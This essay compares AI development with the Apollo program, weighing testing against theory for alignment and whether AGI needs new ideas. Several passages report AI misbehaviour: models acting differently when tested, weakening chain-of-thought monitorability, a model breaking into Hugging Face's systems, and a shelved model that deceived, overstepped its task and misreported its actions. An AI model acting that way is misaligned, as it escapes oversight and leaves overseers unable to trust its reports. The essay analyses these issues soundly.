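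If a plan seems as if it might work and nobody can explain how it would fail, Beth still gives it roughly no chance of reaching the Moon. She gives even a plan that everyone thoroughly understands about an 85% chance, in the best conditions.

An older MIRI essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, divides the problem into three parts: getting the rocket off the ground safely, choosing a landing site, and working out the path between the two. According to the copy that the Future of Life Institute published, a civilization without calculus might reach space after years of trial and error and still be unable to steer to a chosen place. If that is right, AI developers could be executing a known plan for capability while lacking the equivalent of Newton's laws for alignment.

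On Gemini 4, McDivitt aimed his spacecraft at its target and moved away from it, a small real example of what Beth fears. NASA corrected the problem within six months because it already had the theory.

The dialogue works partly because its readers already know that Newton's laws exist, are short, and solve Beth's problem. Nobody knows whether a similarly compact theory of alignment exists. If minds are messier than orbits, researchers could search for one forever while less elegant methods succeeded.

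The rocket analogy also leaves out the main reason for wanting the theory in advance. NASA's first six Ranger probes to the Moon all failed, and the seventh sent back thousands of pictures. If AI developers could fail six times with no worse consequences, Alfonso's approach would be fine. Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that they can't, because a very capable system with the wrong goals might leave nobody able to try again. Nothing in spaceflight supports that argument, so it needs support from elsewhere.

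### The argument for testing

Most AI developers work roughly as Alfonso would. They train a model, test it, correct the problems they find and repeat, and the results have been better than Beth's odds suggest. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly harder to jailbreak, or trick into breaking its rules, than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki considers Astra clearly better aligned, according to 华尔街见闻. As far as anyone outside can tell, theorems about idealized agents contributed little to these improvements.

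Some AI tests resemble Rocketdyne's tests of the F-1 engine. A honeypot evaluation gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, much as Rocketdyne set off bombs in the F-1 to provoke instability. Unlike an engine, a model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the reasons for caution, and six days after publication the company added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

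If a system passes n independent tests without failing, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 5%. After a thousand such tests, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%. A fault that rare would probably never have appeared in Apollo's eleven crewed flights, but at that rate a model that handles a million tasks a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is in doubt because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

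Pachocki is less comfortable with the current methods than OpenAI's progress might suggest. 华尔街见闻 reports that he sees two main ways to teach a model good behavior. Developers can reward it during reinforcement learning, but this works only in situations that training covers. The model that broke into Hugging Face's computers followed a rule against deceiving people but ignored almost every other limit. Alternatively, developers can rely on the idea of goodness that a model absorbs from human writing, but under heavy training on hard problems, such a model learns to find excuses for whatever earns the reward.

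OpenAI has no theory of generalization, so it has relied on reading its models' chain of thought. If training rewards only the outcome and never the written reasoning, a model has no direct incentive to hide its intentions there. This method has also weakened. ZURB quotes OpenAI's admission that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". It isn't clear how much of the decline comes from the new architecture, but a lab's choice of technical approach can evidently affect its alignment problem. NASA's choice of lunar-orbit rendezvous similarly affected the problems it had to solve, because the two astronauts who landed could get home only by rejoining the third in lunar orbit.

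Testing without a theory is a respectable method. It worked for the F-1 because failures were obvious and the tests were at least as harsh as flight. Both conditions partly hold for today's AI models. They will hold less well for models that are better at recognizing tests and concealing what they do, so Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger for those models.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had been tightening its checks for some weeks before September's decision. In August it paused some model work after finding that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. By early September, OpenAI also had an alignment evaluation that could block a model before its staff used it.

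On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorized scope and the other about reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

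This is fairly encouraging for people who trust testing. The tests found the problem before the model was public, and OpenAI gave up a launch date because of them, which is more than NASA's managers did before the 1967 fire. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A setback of about a month looks more like an engineering fault, such as a bad injector, than a gap in basic theory.

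The same events also support Yudkowsky. OpenAI's researchers presumably applied everything they had learned from GPT-6 Astra, and the next model was more capable but less well aligned. They don't seem to have expected this, since they had planned an October launch. Labs can predict a new model's loss quite accurately before they train it, but OpenAI apparently had to build this one to find out whether it would stay within its instructions. The release of a later model doesn't prove that the cause is gone, because the evidence that it is gone comes from the same kinds of tests.

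On the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines for the documentation it thinks developers should need before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI treats it as something to aim for, and admits that making one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

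NASA put a crew on only the third Saturn V flight. It could take that risk because its engineers had tested the parts separately and mostly understood how they would behave together. No AI developer can yet justify relying on a new model in the same way. The Apollo comparison is therefore weakest for alignment, though it remains unclear whether developers need a theory or just much better tests.

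### Problems that Apollo didn't have

NASA never had to worry that a stranger would copy the Saturn V and use it for something else. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Even paying customers may use it to do harm. Semafor reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses so that they could deal with vulnerabilities before wider release. OpenAI also encrypts saved copies of such models and monitors what the models do inside the company. Some of this is ordinary security work, but it takes people and time that NASA could spend on the rocket.

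Getting a model to learn on the job is another problem with no counterpart in Apollo. Developers normally stop changing a model's weights when training ends, and further training on new material can damage its existing knowledge. An AI agent that makes a mistake is about as likely to make it again the next day, unless someone has retrained it or the agent has saved a note. Apollo's engineers did the learning themselves, between flights. When the second Saturn V shook violently in April 1968 and two of its engines shut down early, they found the causes and changed the third rocket.

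## The argument that building AGI is now mostly engineering

Apollo's engineers were still fixing serious faults a year before the landing, so someone can accept that AI has plenty of open problems and still think AGI is an execution problem. The argument for that view has three premises:

1. The present method, which is to train large neural networks with more and more computing power and data, has kept improving AI models.
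2. Obstacles that experts called fundamental have fallen without anyone replacing that method.
3. Companies can buy most of what the method needs.

The conclusion that the remaining work is the same kind as past work also requires the remaining obstacles to resemble those already overcome. Even then, if AI advanced because of occasional big ideas, more work of the same kind will include more big ideas.

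### From Sutton's essay to Altman's claims

The argument owes a lot to *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay that Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published in March 2019. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Many chess researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

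Sutton was writing about which methods work best in the long run. It doesn't follow that researchers already have every method they need, and Sutton has since argued that language models, which learn by imitating text, are the wrong starting point.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has gone much further. In a September 2024 essay he attributed AI's progress to deep learning, which "got predictably better with scale", and to the increasing resources people devoted to it. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", as Time reported. When rumors spread online two weeks later that OpenAI had already built AGI, Altman denied them and told his followers to lower their expectations, according to Fortune (2025).

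In February 2026 Forbes published a profile of Altman by Richard Nieva, online as *Sam Altman Explains Our AI Future* and in print as *The Alchemist of AI*. Altman told Nieva that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but probably no big one. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a short news item about the profile, quotes both remarks. (Brockman used the same word in September, when he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.)

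Later in 2026, Altman said on a podcast that AGI was very near and GPT-5.6 was close to the threshold, according to 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. By late August he was saying AGI would arrive at the end of the year, according to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026).

These statements don't all make the same claim. "We know how to build AGI" describes an execution problem. "A lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" describes something less settled than Apollo, since Low's group at NASA had written in 1961 that a Moon landing needed no breakthrough. Altman has also bet that someone will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, the type of network that language researchers used before it. That would seem to be more than a medium-sized breakthrough.

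Altman told Forbes how quickly physics had led to the atomic bomb, with a theory first and a weapon "a couple decades later." That is quick for a new source of energy, but for most of those decades a large budget could not have bought a bomb.

### Whether the present method is still improving

In 2025 many people thought the gains from pretraining were running out. That February OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far, and users found it only modestly better than smaller models. Most of that year's visible gains came from reinforcement learning instead.

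OpenAI has since published figures that suggest the opposite. In November 2026 it released the prediction error of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same body of internal company code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, about five and a half months bring as much improvement as the previous three years or so. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed this as rare evidence from inside a closed lab. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that Anthropic's curve is also still falling.

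The first premise therefore looks sound. The reason the error began to fall faster matters here, but the figures don't show it. OpenAI may have used much more computing power, better data, or a better method. More code in the training data could also explain some of the change, since the test is on code. Extending the 2022–2025 line into 2026 would have underestimated progress by a factor of seven.

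OpenAI published the figures with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by its chief scientist that perhaps best states the first premise. According to Pachocki, the techniques modern AI uses for different abilities mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, a company that keeps improving the predictor should keep getting more intelligence to harness.

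Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when the error on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. In natural logarithms, that error means the model is on average about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. He adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). Low's group at NASA, by contrast, knew what each extra ton of payload was for. Davidmanheim also notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the error per token, so the same target can't be applied directly to both companies' models.

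### Obstacles that have fallen

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test the ability to learn a new skill from a few examples, which he thought deep learning lacked. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% that December. GPT-6 Astra scores 98.5% on the original version and 95% on a harder second version.

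The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses games. According to 新智元, an agent starts on a 64-by-64 grid with a few keys to press and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Each game has at least six levels. The first may take about five moves and the sixth about fifty. Astra scored 99.9%, and Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, judged that it had effectively reached human level.

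OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement, compares the model with its predecessor on dozens of tests, including these:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Discover the rules of unfamiliar games by playing | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Carry out scientific computing tasks | 22.4% | 64.6% |
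| AutomationBench | Carry out professional workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Do the same with flaws from the previous three months | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Do well on a mixture of tests | 60.9 | 61.2 |

The FrontierMath result is the most impressive. When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of its problems. Epoch added Tier 4, a harder set, in 2025. The percentages in OpenAI's table fit a set of about 41 problems, which would mean that Astra missed one. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, which might have cast doubt on the result, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% without that advantage, and AI systems have since settled famous open problems.

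The ARC-AGI-3 result is harder to interpret because the software around a model can greatly affect its score. OpenAI ran Astra through its own software with two settings changed, though it says the changes were not aimed at the test. In August the chipmaker Nvidia took Claude Opus 5, which scores about 30% on ARC-AGI-3, and added a memory that survives when the model runs out of room for text, along with a supervisor program that pushes the model to another strategy when it keeps repeating itself. The model then scored 100% without any change to its weights. Chollet objected that Nvidia had used the public demonstration games, which he did not regard as the benchmark. Even so, the result is good evidence for the second premise, because memory and persistence look like basic abilities that a language model lacks, and Nvidia's engineers supplied enough of both through added software to reach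 that score.

OpenAI has done something similar in Codex, its coding tool. Astra can keep notes from one stretch of work to the next and search its earlier sessions, so it no longer has to rely on a summary of a summary. The model still doesn't learn from experience as a person does. One of the main disagreements between the two camps is whether notes can adequately replace that kind of learning.

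ExploitBench gives a reason to discount the highest scores. Old software flaws may have appeared in a model's training data, so OpenAI also built a test from flaws less than three months old. Astra scored 100% on the older flaws but 39% on the recent ones, which was still seven times its predecessor's score on the recent flaws. The recent flaws may be harder, but these results are also what one would expect if familiarity with the older flaws had inflated the scores and the improvement between models was real. Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years, and that researchers have found test material in the training data of many models.

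The benchmarks also don't fit well with Altman's remarks. He thought GPT-5.6 was close to the threshold of AGI, but it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Either that test has little to do with AGI, and so Astra's 99.9% is not much evidence about it, or GPT-5.6 was further from AGI than he thought.

### How much paid work AI agents can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) measures how often AI agents can complete freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including video animation, architectural drawings and video games. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

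In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best agent still fails most projects, and the model that scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 failed almost four in five.

This result is worse than one would expect from METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February, so it should have completed about half of these projects if they resembled METR's tasks. Astra, a much later model, completed a fifth. Paid projects have vaguer instructions than METR's tasks, and many involve images, sound or three-dimensional models. Clients also reject work that is nearly right, such as a good animation in which one character's arm passes through a table.

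Supporters of the execution argument will point to the rate of improvement. The odds of success rose from about 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10, a factor of 27 in little more than a year. Another year at that rate would bring the best agent's success rate to about 95%. That calculation, like the whole execution argument, assumes that the projects agents still can't do are hard for the same reasons as the ones they have learned to do. But people who saw the 2.5% success rate as proof of a deep limitation have already had to weaken their claim considerably.

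### What money can buy

Companies can buy computing power. Altman recalled on the podcast that when OpenAI first asked cloud companies, chipmakers and energy suppliers for the amounts it wanted, nearly all of them called the request crazy and said no industry worked that way. Microsoft was the first to agree. At the start of 2025, OpenAI still feared that its income would not keep up with its purchases, so it started consumer and media businesses partly to use the chips. It later dropped much of this because demand for AI grew faster than expected.

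AI companies have an advantage that NASA never had, because AI models are useful enough to sell long before they amount to AGI. A partly completed Moon mission had no customers, and NASA's budget peaked in 1966 and was already falling when Apollo 11 landed. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers, and that the revenue pays for the next round of research and infrastructure. Friar is OpenAI's finance chief and was making a case to investors as well as customers, but it is hard to dispute that sales of current models help fund later ones.

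Data is harder to buy. Developers have already used much of the good text on the public internet, and spending more won't increase the existing supply. They can pay experts to write problems and programmers to build simulated workplaces where models can practice. This works best when a computer can check the result. Having a person judge a month of open-ended research is expensive, and a training run may need thousands of such judgments.

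### How much progress came from better methods

AI has improved mostly through better methods rather than more computing power, which is not what we would expect if companies were simply carrying out a plan to scale up. Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer and whose 2020 formulas encouraged companies to build bigger models, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means methods that reach the same performance with less computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

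Most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than five times as much training compute as GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP three years earlier. They are so much better than GPT-4 that a fivefold increase in compute can't be the main reason.

Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of algorithmic progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They had to compare models that had never taken the same tests, so they gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a steepness a, then fitted all of them together with the formula:

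Score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on that test. With every model on one scale, researchers found that the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. Epoch AI uses the same approach in its capabilities index to distinguish gains due to bigger training runs from gains due to better software.

If methods improve sixfold a year, three years of improvement are equivalent to 6³, or 216, times the computing power. Combined with a fivefold increase in actual computing power, that is like training GPT-4 with about 1,000 times its computing power. Methods account for 77% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the two factors multiply. This is a rough calculation that compares models from two companies, but it agrees with what Kaplan says.

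The sixfold figure could be too low. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high. If that error grew over time, outsiders have credited computing power with some gains that came from methods. But "methods" in these calculations means everything except the amount of computing power, including better training data, some of which companies bought.

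#### One idea and its growing value

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) examined which methods had made language models more efficient to train. An earlier estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Gundlach's team removed the innovations of that period from small modern models to measure how much each had contributed. Together they accounted for less than a factor of ten. Other published innovations might add another factor of ten, which still leaves most of the gain unexplained.

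The explanation is that some innovations help bigger models more. Suppose an old and a new method do equally well at some small amount of computing power. When that amount is multiplied by C, the avoidable loss shrinks as 1/C^0.05 with the old method and as 1/C^0.07 with the new one. The old method would need C^1.4 times the starting amount to match the new one, which is C^0.4 times as much as the new method uses. That ratio is about 6 when C is a hundred and about 250 when C is a million. A researcher who tried both methods on small models would see hardly any difference.

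Gundlach's team found this pattern when it compared the LSTM with the transformer. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, the team could account for a roughly 6,900-fold gain. Most of that gain came from the switch to the transformer, and about nine-tenths came from the switch combined with DeepMind's 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data.

Both sides can cite this result. The transformer came from eight researchers at Google in 2017, and without it the spending of the following years would have bought far less. That counts against describing the whole period as carrying out a known plan. But the idea was so valuable only because companies then spent billions of dollars on it, and for most of the time since, they have been enlarging and adjusting the same basic design. The history looks like one large discovery followed by a long stretch of engineering, though this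 leaves open whether that engineering will lead all the way to AGI.

#### Whether money can buy methods

Finding better methods takes computing power, because researchers have to train models to learn whether a new idea works. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45. In this model, a company that quadruples its research labor, with people or AI agents, makes progress only 2.1 times as fast, because the researchers have to wait for experiments. If it also quadruples the computing power for experiments, it makes progress four times as fast.

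METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these conclusions well. Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers would also have bought them more computing power, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the speed-up from 80% to less than half. If that is right, a large part of the speed-up came from spending on computing power.

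This supports the execution argument, since money can partly buy better methods too. But the exponents in the model are guesses, and they describe the average rate of improvement, so they don't imply that a company will find a particular missing idea by paying for enough experiments.

### Whether reasoning models were part of the plan

The arrival of reasoning models is the change that matters most for the argument. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, an acceleration that roughly coincides with the rise of these models.

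There is a good case that reasoning models were a planned step. OpenAI had worked on reinforcement learning since its founding in 2015. By early 2022, researchers had shown that language models do better on arithmetic problems if they write out their steps. Rewarding a model for steps that lead to right answers was an obvious thing to try, and several groups were trying it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable one about four months later. Since a competitor matched it so quickly, the discovery was probably within reach of the whole field.

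But nobody could be sure beforehand that it would work, or which version would. DeepSeek reported that it had also tried grading each step of the reasoning and searching through possible steps as a chess program does, and that neither worked well at scale. In one experiment it simply rewarded correct final answers in the required format. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and the model learned without instruction to go back and check its work. The method was simple and general and used a lot of computing power, as Sutton would have predicted, but DeepSeek's researchers could not have learned from his essay which simple method to use.

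Chollet thought at the time that it was a new idea. After o3's result on his puzzles, he wrote that nobody could have achieved it by putting more computing power into GPT-4. The earlier scores support this claim. Four years of scaling, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, had raised the score by about five percentage points.

The disagreement depends on what counts as a breakthrough. The table compares reasoning models with some older advances on three possible tests.

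| Advance | Did it need an ingredient that nobody had published? | Did someone have to try it to find out whether it worked? | Would more money for the old approach have done as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the rocket equation for spaceflight, 1903 | No | No | No |
| A stable injector for the F-1, 1965 | No | Yes | Perhaps, with more and smaller engines |
| The transformer, 2017 | Mostly no | Yes | Only at thousands of times the cost |
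| Reasoning models, 2023–2024 | No | Yes | Probably not at any realistic cost |

The first test is too strict. Nothing in the table passes it, including Tsiolkovsky's work, which combined rockets with long-published mathematics. Under the second, Apollo itself needed breakthroughs, because Rocketdyne could find a stable injector only by testing. That makes "breakthrough" too broad a term to distinguish Apollo from anything else.

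The third test is closest to what people mean when they say that AGI needs a breakthrough. Reasoning models probably passed it, and so, for practical purposes, did the transformer, so it is hard to say that AI developers have been executing a known plan since 2020. Their direction was to find general methods that improve with more computing power, and they had to discover at least one important method on the way. Someone who prefers the second test could reply that Rocketdyne worked this way too, but Rocketdyne knew how quickly the engine had to recover from a disturbance, while the people training the first reasoning models didn't know how far the method would go.

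### Breakthroughs on a schedule

Altman's "medium-sized breakthroughs" may be the right description of reasoning models. The ideas needed to build them were available, a few well-funded teams were looking for a way to do it, and more than one succeeded. If AGI needs ten more advances like that, building it will take more discovery than carrying out a known plan, as NASA did with Apollo, but it won't depend on another Newton.

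The computer chip industry is a better precedent for this than Apollo. From the 1990s until 2016, chipmakers published a joint roadmap of how small and fast their circuits would have to become over the next 15 years. They marked a requirement red if nobody yet knew how to manufacture chips that met it. Some red requirements were only a few years away, yet the industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years for most of that time. So people can sometimes plan around discoveries they have not yet made, if they have a long record of making similar ones and several approaches to each problem.

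Engineers can be badly wrong about when a particular technique will be ready. In the late 1990s, chipmakers expected to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light by the mid-2000s, but they began large-scale production with it only around 2019. In the meantime, they stretched the older technique much further than they had expected. AI developers may similarly be able to use notes in place of real learning, or many cheap attempts in place of good judgment.

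Relying on a long list of medium-sized breakthroughs is risky if every one is necessary. Suppose AGI needs ten of them, and each has a 90% chance of arriving within three years, independently of the others. The chance that all ten arrive in time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If developers can do without any two of the ten, the chance rises to about 93%. The chip industry could usually find a substitute for a technique that was late. Nobody has a list of the advances that AGI needs, so the number that have substitutes is unknown.

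## The argument that AGI still needs new ideas

In 2020, Brooks used an analogy with flight to argue that even a long list of medium-sized advances won't produce human-level AI if the whole approach is of the wrong kind. In his analogy, researchers started in 1956 with balloons, kites and gliders, and around 2010 deep learning gave them an engine light enough for powered flight. He expected this kind of AI to change war, trade and travel, as airplanes did, and to improve until its early versions looked absurdly dangerous. But he compared achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, and thought a hundred years of improvements to the basic architecture of current AI would not get anyone there. Someone would have to invent the equivalent of rockets, which use different principles and equations from airplanes.

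### How strong the gravity is

Brooks added that nobody knows how hard it is to leave the ground. For planets of the same density, the speed a spacecraft needs to reach orbit is proportional to the planet's radius. By the rocket equation, a hydrogen rocket needs a mass ratio (fueled mass divided by empty mass) of about 8.5 to reach Earth orbit. On a planet twice as wide, the required speed would roughly double and the mass ratio would be squared, to about 72. On a planet four times as wide, the largest Brooks mentions, it would be over 5,000. A fourfold error in the planet's width would therefore make a forecast of the mass ratio wrong by a factor of hundreds.

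Brooks thinks AI researchers understand their problem about as poorly as people understood spaceflight two hundred years ago, when nobody could have shown whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon. William Moore had worked out the motion of rockets by then, but chemists could not have told him how fast exhaust from the best possible fuel would travel.

Airplanes can't reach the Moon because wings and jet engines need air, and the air runs out. But Brooks doesn't name a similar limit for AI, so the analogy illustrates his view without giving a reason to believe it. It does suggest that progress would level off near such a limit, as airplane altitude records did. Piston-engined airplanes had climbed to 17 km by 1938, and the jet record of 37.65 km, about a hundredth of one percent of the way to the Moon, has stood since 1977. METR's time horizons have not leveled off so far.

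Airplanes and rockets also overlapped more than the analogy suggests. In 1963 the X-15, a piloted, winged aircraft with a rocket engine, reached 108 km after a bomber carried it partway up. It was far too slow to orbit, but it got above nearly all the air because engineers had put a different engine on an airplane. AI developers did something similar when they added large-scale reinforcement learning to language models.

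A commenter on the post objected that only empty space lies between the Earth and the Moon, while many useful systems lie between today's AI and human-level AI, and each might teach researchers something about minds. The commenter preferred a comparison with organic chemistry. People once thought that only a vital force in living things could make organic molecules, but chemists made urea in 1828 and had worked up to vitamin B12 by 1972. This took many new ideas but no single great leap. The commenter admitted that useful intermediates can also mislead people into building longer ladders when they should be building parts of a rocket.

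The years since 2020 fit the chemistry comparison better. AI systems have settled famous mathematical problems but still fail most freelance projects, so it is hard to say how close they are to AGI.

### What AI researchers thought in 2025

Brooks wrote that in surveys of when human-level AI will arrive, he usually gave a wait ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic person. A narrower version of his view was common by March 2025, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those surveyed, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

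This is good evidence that the execution view was a minority opinion among academic researchers, but respondents could have read the question differently depending on whether they counted training models to reason as a current approach. Altman expects AGI to need medium-sized breakthroughs and a better architecture, so he could have joined the 76% without contradicting himself.

The survey is also 21 months old. In the month it appeared, METR estimated that the best model had a time horizon of 50 minutes. The respondents may have been right, but they hadn't seen most of the evidence people would now use to judge the question.

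### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks current AI lacks an understanding of the physical world. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI. The company is building "world models", which are meant to learn how the world behaves in roughly the way a child or an animal does.

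In an interview reported in 凤凰网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) on 30 November, LeCun compared the text used to train a large language model with what a four-year-old has seen:

| | Amount | Data rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 20–30 trillion tokens | 3 bytes per token | 60–90 terabytes |
| A child's sight | 16,000 waking hours | 2 megabytes per second | 115 terabytes |

LeCun compares the text used to train a language model with the data a small child has taken in through the eyes alone, and rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes. The training data is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read without a break. He concludes that nobody will ever reach human-level AI by training only on text.

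The arithmetic is right, but raw bytes are a poor measure of learning. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, and by this count a child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in 7 gigabytes. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that people retain about two bits per second of what they see, hear or read. He measured what adults could later recall or recognize, which leaves out skills like judging distance. But at that rate a four-year-old would have kept about 14 megabytes, or one part in eight million of LeCun's total.

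Children who are blind from birth get none of this visual data, yet they can grow up to do the same intellectual work as anyone else. They presumably learn how objects behave through touch and hearing. That explanation is consistent with LeCun's broader claim about contact with the world, but it doesn't answer the objection to his calculation.

Some AI models have also been trained on far more hours of visual data than a child has seen. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model of the kind LeCun favors, which predicts a compressed description of what happens next in a video instead of every pixel. Meta's researchers trained it on over a million hours of video, about sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, though at much lower resolution. After another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could direct a robot arm in an unfamiliar laboratory to pick up and put down new objects,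 succeeding about 65% to 80% of the time. This is impressive for so little robot data but well short of what a four-year-old can do, so the child's advantage probably doesn't come from a larger quantity of visual data.

Even if LeCun's conclusion is true, it may not be a strong objection to the leading companies' approach, because their models no longer learn only from text. They also train on images and in simulated workplaces. LeCun would say that this is still too little contact with the real world, but that claim is much harder to test than whether a model learns only from text.

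Some of Yann LeCun's earlier claims were easier to test, and they have not held up. In January 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by 2023.

He also argued that a language model's errors must compound, because any token can introduce a mistake. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of error and the model couldn't recover, a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models now solve hard problems after writing more than 10,000 tokens because they can detect and correct their mistakes, which he assumed they couldn't do.

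凤凰网 also mentions a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who thinks language models lack the creative leaps of human genius. Zahavy proposes that AI systems act in simulated worlds to build physical intuition before they write down a formula. This may matter for physics and for a challenge like Hassabis's Einstein test. It seems less necessary for mathematics, since Claude, Anthropic's model, has never handled an object but proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the mathematician Levent Alpöge in November 2026.

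### Robots

If current AI lacks physical understanding, that should be most obvious in robots. In January 2018, Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He grades his predictions publicly every New Year's Day, and New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks on the state of AI and Robotics* (2026) reprints parts of the latest scorecard.

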